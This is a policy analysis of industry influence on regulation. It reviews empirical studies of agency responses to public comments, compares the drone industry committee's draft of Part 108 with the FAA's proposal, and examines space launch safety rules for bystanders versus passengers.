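More recent studies have used much larger samples. Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and separated the binding text from the agency's published explanation of it. When an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text in response about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation, as reported in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), is that an agency cites its critics to build a record it can defend in court while keeping its own policy.

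Love's result is a good reason not to treat a citation as evidence of influence. But an unchanged text can be what the commenter wanted, because a company that helped write a proposal may comment only to support it.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, describe agencies as broadly responsive. They collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match comments to individual provisions. Agencies adopted the wording of about 11% of the comments matched to provisions they had rewritten, and of 26% of those matched to newly added provisions. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of cases the models had labelled as direct adoption.

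These results are compatible with Love's. Love started from the comments that agencies cited, including those on text that stayed the same, while Spangher and colleagues calculated adoption rates only for text that changed. An agency could adopt a quarter of the suggestions on its new provisions and still make no change in response to most of the comments it cited.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, compared 12,243 individual requirements proposed in EPA rules from 2010 to 2022 with the final versions. Commenters had addressed only 5.6% of them. The EPA revised 69% of the requirements that drew five or more commenters and 51.5% of the rest, but among requirements in the same rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to establish any effect of the comments. Most revisions affected requirements that no commenter in the sample had addressed. Internal reconsideration, White House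 review, the threat of lawsuits and private contact with industry could all produce that pattern.

Missing comments may also explain part of it. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, a format many organisations use, and Fan and Yao recovered only a sample of those files. Trade associations may therefore have commented at length on some requirements that appear to have drawn no comment.

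Fan and Yao also found that the EPA revised requirements at similar rates whether they had at least one opponent (62%) or at least one supporter (68%). "Revised" in their study covers tightening, loosening and rewording, so this can be consistent with the finding that 83% of changes to the air pollution rules weakened them. Their sample also favours rulemakings that attracted a lot of attention, while the air pollution rules were technical and drew about 40 comments each, so industry had less opposition.

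Differences in method therefore explain most of the disagreement among the newer studies, but they don't fully explain the disagreement between Golden and the Yackees, who asked much the same question. The Yackees studied more rules and chose ones of low public interest, where business should have the most influence, while Golden read fewer rules more closely. Applying both methods to the same rules would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of rules.

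All of these researchers also have trouble measuring whether a change matters. Fan and Yao first used software that measured how similar the two texts were. It classed 58 of the requirements that had drawn the most comment as merely reworded. Human readers then checked whether the new version would require a company to behave differently, and after their corrections only 15 remained in that class. In the invented rule for delivery carts, deleting one zero would reduce the stopping test from 3,000 runs to 300. A cart that fails five times as often as the city accepts would then have a 22% chance of getting a permit instead of almost none.

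The finding that companies usually push to remove requirements may not carry over to products that are prohibited by default, such as drones and robotaxis. Most factories covered by the EPA rules were already running, so they saved money when the agency dropped or delayed a rule. A company that needs permission to deploy would not save money this way. It might ask for a weaker requirement, but it has less reason to fight the whole rule or file a large number of objections.

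### Information capture and the AI dockets

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, lead author of the air pollution study, has also described "information capture," a form of influence that doesn't depend on persuading anyone. A court may strike down a rule if the agency answers a significant comment badly, so when a large company files more pages, at little cost to itself, the agency's staff spend their time on its technical points. Groups with fewer experts can then no longer follow the argument or afford to take part.

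*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reports research finding that organised interests tended to submit massive comments that seemed intended to "pack the record" for later litigation, while individuals sent mass comments with little new information.

Spangher and colleagues say their data confirm Wagner's theory at scale. Industry's arguments were mainly economic in 63% of cases and mainly about safety in 2%, while labour unions argued mainly about safety in 39%. Law firms concentrated on legal arguments. Agencies have to consider costs and legal authority, so industry and its lawyers are at least raising issues officials must address. But the subject of the comments doesn't show whether their volume overwhelmed the agency, and many of these rules had little to do with safety.

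Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in AI policy. They collected comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, where agencies had proposed rules or asked for information, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, and only individuals cited less than businesses did. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

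That conclusion is narrower than it may appear, because Wagner's theory concerns volume, and a comparison at equal length removes much of the difference in volume. The researchers also excluded appended reports, where a company might put its technical material, and counted only references to identifiable sources. They would therefore have missed evidence such as a developer's description of its own unpublished test results. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests companies may leave some of the evidence to the associations that represent them.

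The result is still awkward for companies that call for "evidence-based" AI policy, since it shows that they cite little outside evidence when they write to the government. It cannot show what they gained by writing, because many of the dockets never led to a rule. A company that needs a permit also has less reason to put its best evidence in a public comment, because it can include that evidence in its application.

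Interviews can reveal some of the influence that doesn't appear in public comments. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems the government takes up, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and information management in nine. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals.

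These counts record how many experts thought of a channel, and a frequently mentioned channel may still have little effect. Many experts mentioned agenda-setting, which suggests a gap in the statistics, because samples of rules leave out any rule that nobody proposed. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) instead used news coverage of major AI events. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh. News coverage can reveal conduct missing from official records, but it favours conduct that journalists find newsworthy.

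### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, whose theory of drug approval appears above, set a demanding standard for showing capture in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013). A critic must show that the industry intended to shift policy in its own favour, that it acted in a way that could have caused the shift, and that the shift harmed the public. To show harm, the critic must state what the public interest required clearly enough for others to dispute it. Tran and colleagues note that a match between a rule and an industry's preferences does not by itself meet this standard.

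Intent matters because a company can benefit from a bad rule that it did nothing to obtain, and action matters because companies want many things they never get. Loss is the hardest part to prove, and the comment studies provide almost no evidence of it because they count changes to a text. A weaker requirement harms the public only if the stronger one would have given protection worth its cost.

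The air pollution rules come closer to meeting the standard than most. The corporate official with the 300-page draft described both an intention to influence the EPA and the steps taken to do so. The loss can be measured against a benchmark set by Congress, which required existing plants to match at least the average of the cleanest 12% in their industry. According to Wagner and colleagues, environmental groups won their challenges to five of the six rules that courts decided. The EPA had, for example, repeatedly declined to limit certain pollutants because most plants had not yet found ways to control them.

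Those rulings show that the EPA set some limits more leniently than the law allowed. They do not prove that industry caused the error, since an agency short of time and data could make the same mistake without any pressure. The five rules are also weak evidence about the other 84, which no court decided, because environmental groups presumably sued where they expected to win. A researcher would need a draft the EPA wrote before companies became involved to establish the cause. Wagner and colleagues had no such draft, because industry often became involved before the agency had written one.

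## Drones: the industry committee's draft compared with the government's proposal

For drones, industry's own draft of the rules is public, which is evidence that Wagner and colleagues lacked for air pollution. There is still no FAA draft from before companies became involved. A committee led mainly by companies that sell or use drones published the industry draft in 2022, and the FAA published its proposal in August 2025. Comparing the two shows what the agency kept from the industry draft and which dangerous drones each version would stop from flying.

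### From near-prohibition to waivers

For years the FAA treated commercial drone flights as unlawful unless it had approved them individually. In 2012 Congress let the agency exempt low-risk operators before a general rule existed. The FAA granted the first exemptions to six film and television production companies in September 2014, and had granted more than 5,000 by mid-2016.

The general rule, Part 107, followed in June 2016. It lets anyone who has passed a written test fly a drone under 55 pounds for business, usually no higher than 400 feet, without asking the FAA each time. It sets no standards for how manufacturers design or build drones. Its main protection is that the pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone.

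Flying a drone beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS) still required a waiver or exemption. Aviation rules require every pilot to watch for and avoid other aircraft, and a drone has nobody on board to do that. The FAA also expected other pilots to have trouble seeing such small aircraft, so Part 107 requires drones to give way to all other aircraft. The agency accepted that sensors might one day replace the pilot's eyes, but considered them too immature in 2016. A company that wanted to fly further usually had to post observers along the route or send a chase plane, which could cost more than the flight was worth.

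### A committee to make the flights routine

In June 2021 the FAA convened a rulemaking committee on drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). Under its charter, the committee was to recommend requirements that would make these flights safe, "scalable" and "economically viable", so its job was to work out how to allow them, not whether to. One co-chair came from Amazon, whose Prime Air unit delivers parcels by drone, and the other from Air Methods, which operates medical helicopters. The FAA BVLOS Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Final Report* (2022) also lists Zipline, a drone delivery company, as leader of the working group on safety, the environment and security. Other working group leaders came from the drone companies Wing and Skydio, UPS's drone airline and BNSF Railway.

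Of the 86 voting members, 44 accepted the report as written, 20 accepted it with comments, 10 voted against it, 4 abstained and 8 did not vote. The opponents included associations of airline pilots, private pilots, helicopter operators and aircraft manufacturers, as well as three civil liberties groups. None of the opponents had led a working group. Supporters included companies that would profit, but the air traffic controllers' union and the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, also accepted the report as written.

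The size of the majority is weak evidence of the draft's quality, because the FAA chose the committee's members. Power companies, railways, telephone networks and an insurer had votes, and many of them wanted to use drones or sell services to drone operators. Few members represented people who fly small aircraft at low altitude.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that voted against the report, wrote in its letter of dissent that industry representatives led the committee, set its agenda and dominated it in numbers, and that technical language effectively excluded outsiders from important discussions (FAA BVLOS Aviation Rulemaking Committee, *Statement of Concurrence / Non-Concurrence*, 2022). It called the report "a brief arguing mainly for the advantages of drones", but praised the FAA's staff as helpful and open to its views. The list of working group leaders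 supports EFF's account, though EFF had lost the argument and had reason to complain.

### The cost of waiting for waivers

The companies complained mainly about delay. According to the committee's report, an application for a waiver or exemption could take years. The FAA had never said how safe a drone had to be, so its staff often referred difficult applications to their superiors. A company that built and flew its own drones also needed separate approvals for the aircraft, the operation and the airspace. Many applicants could not afford to wait, since about two-thirds of the operators in one industry survey had revenues below $100,000.

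The committee said uncertain regulation had caused five ventures to close or stop work. One was Airware, which had raised $118 million. This is weak evidence, because start-ups also fail when rivals have better products. Another of the five, Facebook's Aquila, was meant to beam internet access from the stratosphere, so a rule for flights below 400 feet would not have saved it.

The committee's safety argument for faster approval is better. People die every year inspecting power lines from helicopters and spraying crops from small aircraft, and drones can do some of this work with nobody on board. Delay may therefore lead to more deaths, though the committee did not estimate how many. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects routine drone flights to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, but only if the government gets the safety design right.

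The committee also asked the FAA to start using its recommendations as a basis for waivers while the agency wrote the rule. This could have given the draft influence long before any public comment. In 2023 the FAA allowed four companies to fly drones beyond the operator's sight without observers on the ground, including Zipline and UPS's drone airline, which had both led working groups.

### Seven provisions compared

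The committee called its draft Part 108, and the FAA kept the number for its proposal.

| Provision | Committee's draft (2022) | FAA's proposal (2025) | Kind of rule | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position | The crewed aircraft gives way | The same, with exceptions near airports and in some other places | Lenient in both | Followed, with limits |
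| Detecting those aircraft | Not required | Required in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas | Lenient, then rigorous in some places | Tightened in part |
| Acceptable level of risk | One limit for all flights, which operators may meet by qualitative arguments | No single limit, but stricter conditions over denser populations | Procedural, then partly rigorous | Dropped |
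| Proof that the aircraft is safe | Manufacturer's declaration for many drones, plus an inspection for heavier ones | Manufacturer's declaration for all | Mostly procedural in both | Followed, with changes both ways |
| Pilot certificates | New rating with a written test | None | Rigorous, then procedural | Dropped |
| Security vetting | Existing checks on pilots, with more near sensitive sites | Government checks on key staff | Rigorous in both | Tightened |
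| Privacy | Voluntary good practice | No limit on what drones may record | Lenient in both | Followed |

The committee did not necessarily cause the similarities between its draft and the proposal. The FAA had asked in the committee's charter for a rule that would make these flights routine, Congress ordered one in 2024, and in June 2025 President Trump gave the agency 30 days to propose it. The proposal's requirements for pilots are also looser than those the committee had requested, so the committee's draft can't explain them.

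### Right of way and detection

Many aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position. US rules require it around major airports but not in most low-altitude airspace. In late 2021, about 107,000 of the country's 220,000 active general aviation aircraft (those used for most civil flying outside the airlines, from private trips to crop spraying) had one. A drone can detect these aircraft with a simple receiver. Detecting the others requires equipment such as radar, cameras or microphones, which adds cost and weight.

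The committee proposed that, at low altitude, a crewed aircraft would keep the right of way over a drone only if it broadcast its position, and would otherwise have to yield. Within 100 feet of a structure, such as a building or power line, the drone would have the right of way over all other aircraft. It would still have to avoid any aircraft it detected, but it would not need equipment that could detect one that was not broadcasting. In the committee's table of risks, the entry for crewed aircraft without a transmitter includes the words "Accept Risk".

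Pilots replied that this moved the risk onto them, since they would have to give way to something they often could not see. The committee's own evidence supports them. In an Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University experiment it cited, pilots approaching to land spotted a small drone in only 12 of 40 encounters, and in 3 of 22 when the drone was stationary. The committee also estimated that pilots see and avoid only about 17.5% of other aircraft, because they notice about 70% of those in view and can see only about a quarter of the surrounding airspace.

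The committee drew a different conclusion from the same figures. It reasoned that if pilots are so bad at spotting other traffic, most collisions at low altitude are avoided because few aircraft fly there, and changing the right of way should make little difference. But poor human vision is also a good reason to require the drone to detect the aircraft. Under the draft, if the two were on a collision course, the only safeguard would be the weaker one, the pilot's eyesight.

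A rough calculation shows how much a detection requirement could reduce the risk of collision. Suppose a drone and a silent aircraft are on course to collide. If only the crewed aircraft's pilot can prevent the collision, and does so 17.5% of the time, about 82% of such encounters end in a collision. If the drone also has a sensor that lets it detect and avoid nine out of ten silent aircraft, about 8% do. A route flown without the sensor would be equally safe only if it had a tenth as many of these encounters.

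The committee had an estimate of traffic near power lines. A study for a project of Xcel Energy, a power company on the committee's membership list, estimated the risk of a collision there at 2.2 per 100 million flight hours. That is about forty times lower than the committee's figure of one collision per 1.08 million hours for crewed aircraft flying by sight. But this is an average, and the danger falls mainly on the few people who work close to the lines, such as helicopter patrol crews. The helicopter operators' association voted against the report.

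The FAA kept the committee's basic idea but limited it. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that silent aircraft would not have to yield when arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, or when flying over the most densely populated areas or in the Class B or C airspace around busy airports. The FAA also reduced the strip around structures from 100 feet to 50 and limited it to certain infrastructure.

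These limits help, but the exception for Class B and C airspace protects relatively few aircraft because most aircraft there must already broadcast their position. Aircraft that don't broadcast are more common in the countryside, where the proposal would let drones fly without being able to detect them. The provision is therefore lenient. It would allow flights by a drone that cannot detect a crop-spraying aircraft that has no transmitter, while Part 107 would require a waiver for the same drone unless someone on the ground could see it. Traffic counts could change this assessment if they showed that drones would rarely enough encounter aircraft that don't broadcast, across the areas where the drones would fly.

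Pilots whose aircraft don't broadcast their position could recover the right of way by buying a transmitter, so the rule would shift some of the cost of avoiding collisions to these third parties as well. The committee acknowledged the burden by encouraging the FAA to consider reviving a subsidy for transmitters. Owners whose aircraft already broadcast would lose little, except near structures.

### How much risk is acceptable

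The committee wanted a single risk limit for all drone flights that was "no more restrictive than the accepted fatality rates of general aviation". This wording caps how strict the FAA could be but sets no minimum. Elsewhere in the report, the committee referred to aligning the limit with those rates, which would have been a firmer commitment.

The comparison is less generous to drones than it sounds, because the committee counted only deaths among people in other aircraft and on the ground. It left out general aviation's own pilots and passengers, who make up most of its deaths. The committee reasoned that people already accept these risks. However, a private pilot who flies carelessly near another aircraft also risks their own life, while a drone's operator does not.

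A limit per flight hour also allows more deaths as traffic grows. Suppose the limit were one death on the ground per 10 million flight hours. A fleet flying a million hours a year could meet it with one death every ten years. If drones flew 100 million hours a year, they could meet the same limit with ten deaths a year.

The draft's larger weakness is how operators would prove that they met the limit. They could use measurements, qualitative arguments or both, and choose their own precautions. On flights where the draft treated the risk to people on the ground as already controlled, the operator would inspect the drone and its instructions and decide whether it had the required capabilities. A drone that failed too often could pass, because nobody would have to measure its failure rate. This part of the draft is therefore procedural. The committee's ballots show that the Organization of Black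 Aerospace Professionals accepted the report but took exception to its target level of safety.

The FAA proposed stricter conditions where more people live, instead of a single limit. The committee had argued against relying on population density, partly because Americans spend only about 7% of their time outdoors and a roof can protect people from a falling drone. That argument is reasonable for small drones, but the committee's draft also covered aircraft with up to 800,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, about as much as a two-seat light aeroplane at full speed, and a roof offers much less protection from these.

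Population density is a crude measure, since a stadium may be full one day and empty the next, but it lets the FAA check a drone's route against a map without relying on the operator's judgement. The proposal is therefore partly rigorous, because it can keep drones away from places where a crash would endanger many people, though it sets no overall failure rate.

### Proof that the aircraft and its crew are safe

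The committee thought that getting a type certificate, which airliners need, took too long for drones, whose makers may replace a model within a few years. For many smaller drones, it proposed that the manufacturer declare compliance with a standard the FAA had accepted, usually a consensus standard. Neither the FAA nor its representative would have to approve the drone first, but the FAA could audit the manufacturer later. Heavier drones on riskier flights would also need a certificate and a final inspection by the FAA or someone it had authorised.

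The FAA proposed declarations for all drones under the new rule, up to 1,320 pounds including cargo. This is stricter than the committee's draft for the drones that operators could have assessed themselves, but looser for the heavier ones that would have needed an inspection.

Whether a declaration stops a dangerous drone depends on what the standard requires and who checks the results. A standard might require hundreds of hours of flight without a serious failure, and an independent laboratory might witness the tests. The committee recommended only that the FAA "consider allowing" outside organisations to audit compliance. Two of the bodies that write aviation standards, ASTM International and SAE International, had seats on the committee and voted for the report. Industry may therefore help set key requirements, such as the number of flight hours, after the rule is final. Until those standards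 exist, the declaration is mostly procedural, because a manufacturer can satisfy it with its own tests and paperwork.

One clause in the FAA's proposal would exclude some drones however safe they are. It would accept only those made in the United States or in a country with a suitable US airworthiness agreement, which would shut out the Chinese companies that dominate the market. American manufacturers would benefit, but the committee had not requested this. It had criticised citizenship requirements that the government imposed on drone operators for economic reasons as "an unjustifiable barrier to entry". National security politics is a more likely explanation for the clause than the committee's influence.

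The committee was stricter than the agency on pilots. It proposed a new rating for flights beyond the pilot's sight, with a written test that the applicant's employer would not mark. Companies would provide practical training through their own programmes for most operations in which one person oversaw several drones. The written test is rigorous by this report's definition, because a person who did not understand the airspace could fail it. But it would not detect a faulty drone and would cost companies very little, so the committee's support for it is weak evidence that companies wanted strict rules.

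The FAA's proposal dropped the pilot certificate. The operator would instead appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, and be responsible for training them. The committee had supplied part of the reasoning when it argued that software makes most of the decisions in a highly automated operation, so it would be "disingenuous" to hold a pilot responsible for flights that the pilot could not influence. But an operations supervisor still decides whether to suspend flights in bad weather or after a malfunction, and the FAA would not test whether that person knew how to make those decisions. This part of the proposal is procedural, because an operator could comply by filling the posts and documenting the training.

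### Why security gained more than privacy

Drone pilots already go through government security checks when they get a certificate. The committee thought these checks were enough for most flights and wanted closer vetting only for flights near sensitive sites. The FAA, working with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), proposed that supervisors, flight coordinators and certain other staff pass a TSA check. This check is rigorous about security, because the government can refuse someone it considers a threat, but it doesn't test whether that person can fly safely.

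The government had a practical reason to add these checks, since the existing route for vetting would disappear without pilot certificates. Security agencies also had leverage that the pilots and privacy groups lacked. According to the committee's report, the agencies blocked expanded drone operations in 2016, during the government's internal review, until officials dealt with their concerns. Companies that needed the rule therefore had good reason to accept security requirements.

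EFF and two other civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had no such veto. In a December 2021 memo to the committee, they warned that delivery companies could use their flights to gather data about people below. A drone might record which homes were occupied, follow customers home from a shop or collect identifiers from their phones. The groups asked for mandatory disclosure and a role for local communities in decisions about drone flights.

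On privacy, the committee recommended operator training, voluntary good practice or further public consultation, and found general agreement that lawmakers should consider legislating privacy protections. EFF dissented, arguing that voluntary principles gave companies no real incentive to comply. The FAA has long treated privacy as largely outside its safety mission, and its proposal set no limits on what drones may record. Even the most intrusive camera drone could qualify, which makes the proposal lenient in the ordinary sense, though the FAA has no accepted level of privacy risk to compare it with.

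The committee's treatment of privacy also fits the prediction that companies have little reason to accept protections for people who are not their customers. The privacy groups argued that abuses by a few operators could turn the public against the whole industry. That risk might have given careful companies a reason to support binding limits, but the committee mostly recommended educating the public about the benefits of drones.

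### What the safety record can show

The committee supported its case with the industry's safety record. It reported that, by early 2022, drone flights under the existing rules had caused no deaths and one serious injury. This record is encouraging, but it does not show that flights would be safe under the draft's looser conditions. Most flights under Part 107 took place within sight of the pilot or an observer, and those beyond sight took place under waivers or exemptions with stricter conditions than the draft's.

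The report also gives no total for the hours flown. The committee estimates that a crewed aircraft flying by sight has a mid-air collision about once every 1.08 million hours. Drones would need to fly about 3.2 million hours without hitting a crewed aircraft to show, with 95% confidence, that they collide less often. They would also have to fly those hours under the new right-of-way rules and among a similar mix of aircraft.

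In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone struck a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York, and damaged a rotor blade, though the helicopter landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the hobbyist for deliberately flying the drone out of sight. Because the flight was illegal, it is weak evidence about companies with permission to fly, but it shows that a helicopter pilot may have no chance to avoid even a small drone.

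Companies with permission to fly have accidents too. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The FAA also receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but these are a poor measure of the risk from commercial flights because many sightings are unconfirmed and the operator is often unknown.

To get better data, the FAA would need operators to report their flight hours as well as their failures. The committee wanted this reporting to be voluntary and warned against demanding proprietary information. The FAA proposed to make some reporting compulsory. Compulsory reporting would let the agency compare failure rates between companies and tighten the rule if drones proved more dangerous than expected, although it would learn of the danger only after flights had begun.

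### The comments reopened in 2026

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and 16 months after publication to finish the rule. The agency published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost a year late, which made the final rule due by 7 December 2026.

In January 2026, Ryan reports, the FAA reopened public comments on right of way and electronic conspicuity, meaning devices that make an aircraft's position visible to others. The committee's majority had overruled its dissenters on right of way four years earlier. Reopening the comments let the FAA gather evidence and made it legally easier to change those parts of the proposal, but did not commit the agency to any change.

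A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, further supported the pilots' position. According to Ryan, the report (GAO-26-107648) identified gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The right-of-way proposal depends on this planning, because if an aircraft does not broadcast its position and a drone cannot detect it, the two have no electronic means of avoiding each other.

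The final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline. If it requires drones to detect aircraft that aren't transmitting, wherever they fly, public comments and outside scrutiny will have secured a requirement that the pilots could not get on the committee. If the clause stays unchanged, pilots without transmitters will have to give way to drones that many of them will not see.

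## Space launch: one industry with different rules for bystanders and passengers

The FAA also licenses private rocket launches, where federal law protects bystanders more strictly than passengers. A company may not launch until it has shown that the risk to people on the ground is below a fixed limit. But it may sell seats on the same rocket without meeting any federal standard for passengers' chance of survival, because Congress has barred the FAA from setting one except after an accident or a near miss. The same companies and agency are involved in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

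### The casualty limit for the public

The current rule, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, limits the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch. If companies flew 10,000 launches exactly at that limit, there would be about one casualty among bystanders in total, on average.

In a simplified version of the calculation, the operator multiplies three numbers. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of failing, debris from a failure has a 5% chance of reaching people, and debris that reaches people causes 0.08 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.8 in 10,000, and the launch passes. If the chance of failure is 3%, the result is 1.2 in 10,000 and the launch fails. The operator could improve the rocket or choose a path over fewer people. A real analysis covers each kind of failure in each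 phase of flight, and includes toxic gas and blast waves as well as debris.

A launch could meet the main limit, which is an average, while concentrating the danger on a few people, so the rule also limits the risk to any individual bystander to one in a million per launch. A launch could also meet the main limit despite a small chance of disaster, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that injures nine people. The operator must therefore protect against such events in one of three ways. It can be ready to abort the flight, for example by destroying the rocket in the air. It can show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Or it can demonstrate very high reliability, which under FAA guidance could take 87,000 flights without a failure.

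The hypothetical rocket meets the main limit, but a failure would cause 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.004, expected casualties, which exceeds the 0.001 threshold. It would therefore need an abort system. A more reliable engine wouldn't change that, because the calculation assumes that the failure has already happened.

This rule is rigorous because it would stop an identifiable dangerous launch and the FAA checks the evidence. The operator does the calculation, but must use a method of analysis that the agency has accepted in advance. The operator may propose an equally safe alternative to most other requirements. It needs a waiver to exceed the main limits, according to the FAA's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), which issued the current rule, known as Part 450.

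The main weakness is that the limit applies to a calculated estimate of risk. Distinguishing a 2% chance of failure from a 3% chance would take more than a thousand launches, and a new rocket has not flown at all. The rule partly compensates by requiring methods whose results match past accidents or tend to overestimate the risk.

The safety record can't show whether the risk calculations are right. In *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities* (2023), which it wrote for Congress, the FAA counted more than 500 licensed launches and re-entries since 1989, with no deaths or serious injuries among the public. The chance of that result would have been 95% if every flight had been exactly at today's risk limit, and still about 61% if every flight had been ten times as dangerous.

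The limit came from the government, not from companies. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, convened to review Part 450, traces the current figures in its *Recommendation Report* (2026) to the federal launch ranges, the government-run sites from which most early commercial rockets flew. An older text of the Code of Federal Regulations allowed only 0.3 expected casualties per 10,000 launches from debris, with separate limits for other hazards. By 2019, according to a copy of the rule on LegalFix, a single limit of 1 in 10,000 covered all hazards together, so the limit on debris had loosened before Part 450 existed. The hypothetical rocket, with 0.8 in 10,000 from debris alone, would have failed the older rule.

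### What the law gives passengers

Passengers get information about risk instead of a limit on it. Under a 2004 law, a company must tell them in writing about the risks of the flight and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the US government has not certified the vehicle. The company must also train passengers for emergencies, and passengers must sign away their right to sue the company or the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). This arrangement, called informed consent, is procedural because a company can meet it with a very dangerous vehicle as long as it describes the danger.

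The same law barred the FAA for eight years from proposing rules for the safety of people on board. Supporters call this ban the "learning period". Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently in December 2024, and it now runs until 1 January 2028, more than 23 years after it began. The FAA may still propose rules about a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so.

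The limit on risk to the public also gives passengers some protection, because a rocket that rarely fails is safer for everyone. But the two groups' interests can conflict, since blowing up a rocket that has strayed towards a town may save the town and kill the people on board. The 2026 committee makes a similar point about capsules returning from orbit, where a destruct system would endanger the crew and scatter debris over the public.

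The size of the risk to passengers is uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies had flown 36 suborbital missions with people on board by May 2025, and one had ended in a fatal accident. That is a rate of 2.8%, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be from under 0.1% to about 15%. No orbital mission had ended in a fatal accident. NASA, which buys seats for its astronauts, requires a design whose estimated chance of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. Even that is about 3,700 times the one-in-a-million limit for an individual bystander.

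The industry acknowledges the gap. The Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee (COMSTAC), the FAA's panel of industry advisers until the agency closed it in 2025, wrote that "spaceflight occupant risk clearly exceeds public risk requirements". It expected this to stay true for the foreseeable future.

In 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The crash is the only event so far to trigger the exception to the ban, and the FAA issued no new rules in response. The National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, had not recommended any. The industry can reasonably cite this as a sign that expert investigators saw no need for a rule. The case also shows that the exception allows the FAA to make rules after an accident but doesn't require it to.

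### Whether to end the ban

Companies that fly people have argued for keeping the ban. In 2023 the operators on COMSTAC, which then included every such company in the United States, said they "unanimously agree that the learning period is crucial". They argued mainly that the vehicles, which include capsules, winged spaceplanes and balloons, differ too much for common rules, that there have been too few flights to learn from, and that the FAA was short of staff and already struggling with launch licences. A senior SpaceX executive added that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage", before safer technology arrived.

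These are serious arguments, particularly the last, because a rule written around one company's capsule could block a safer design that works differently. But that objection applies to rules that prescribe a design, and the FAA planned to write performance-based rules.

Congress had asked for an independent opinion, and the FAA hired RAND, a non-profit research organisation. In *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) recommended letting the ban expire, giving the FAA more resources and convening committees to advise on what should follow. They did not recommend any particular rule or say when one would be appropriate, so their advice supported letting the agency start work but did not imply that the industry was ready to comply.

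Much of the dispute concerns consensus standards. The industry wants to develop voluntary standards first, so that later rules can build on them, but progress has been limited. According to *Report recommends Congress allow full regulation of commercial human spaceflight*, on the blog Behind the Black, RAND counted 20 published standards related to commercial spaceflight but found that companies had not adopted them in a way outsiders could verify. Ligor and colleagues could not assess individual companies' safety practices because the companies treat them as proprietary.

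The FAA offered several reasons for the slow progress on standards. Companies need their engineers to build vehicles rather than attend standards meetings. Nobody outside the companies checks whether they follow the standards. And without legal requirements, the people drafting standards have little guidance on what the standards should achieve. If this last reason is right, waiting for standards before writing rules could delay both indefinitely. RAND's researchers did not find that the ban itself had helped standards develop, which supports the FAA on this point.

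The FAA told Congress in 2023 that it and the industry were ready to develop a new safety framework. That year it convened a rulemaking committee on passenger safety, as it had for drones. The committee reported in April 2025 that it did not see "an urgent need for a new safety framework", because the industry was still at an early stage. It thought work on standards was keeping pace with the industry's slow growth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). It also wanted new indicators of readiness. The existing ones set no measurable targets, as RAND had also noticed, so neither side can show that the industry has reached them.

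Without a target, the argument for waiting can be made indefinitely. COMSTAC said the industry would be ready for rules when flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". By then many passengers would have flown without any federal standard.

The ban meets part of Carpenter's test for capture. Companies publicly supported extending it, and Congress did so although the FAA disagreed, so if the industry captured anyone, it was Congress rather than the FAA. It is harder to show that the public has lost anything. No passenger or government astronaut had died on a commercial flight by November 2026, and nobody has identified a vehicle that a rule would have kept on the ground.

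### How companies shaped the launch rule

The same industry wanted quick action on the rules for launch licences. The old rules set different requirements for expendable and reusable rockets, and companies routinely sought waivers from some provisions. In March 2018 the FAA convened a committee of companies to advise on replacing these rules, and the committee finished its report within eight weeks. SpaceX, Blue Origin, Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which compete for the same customers, agreed on most points.

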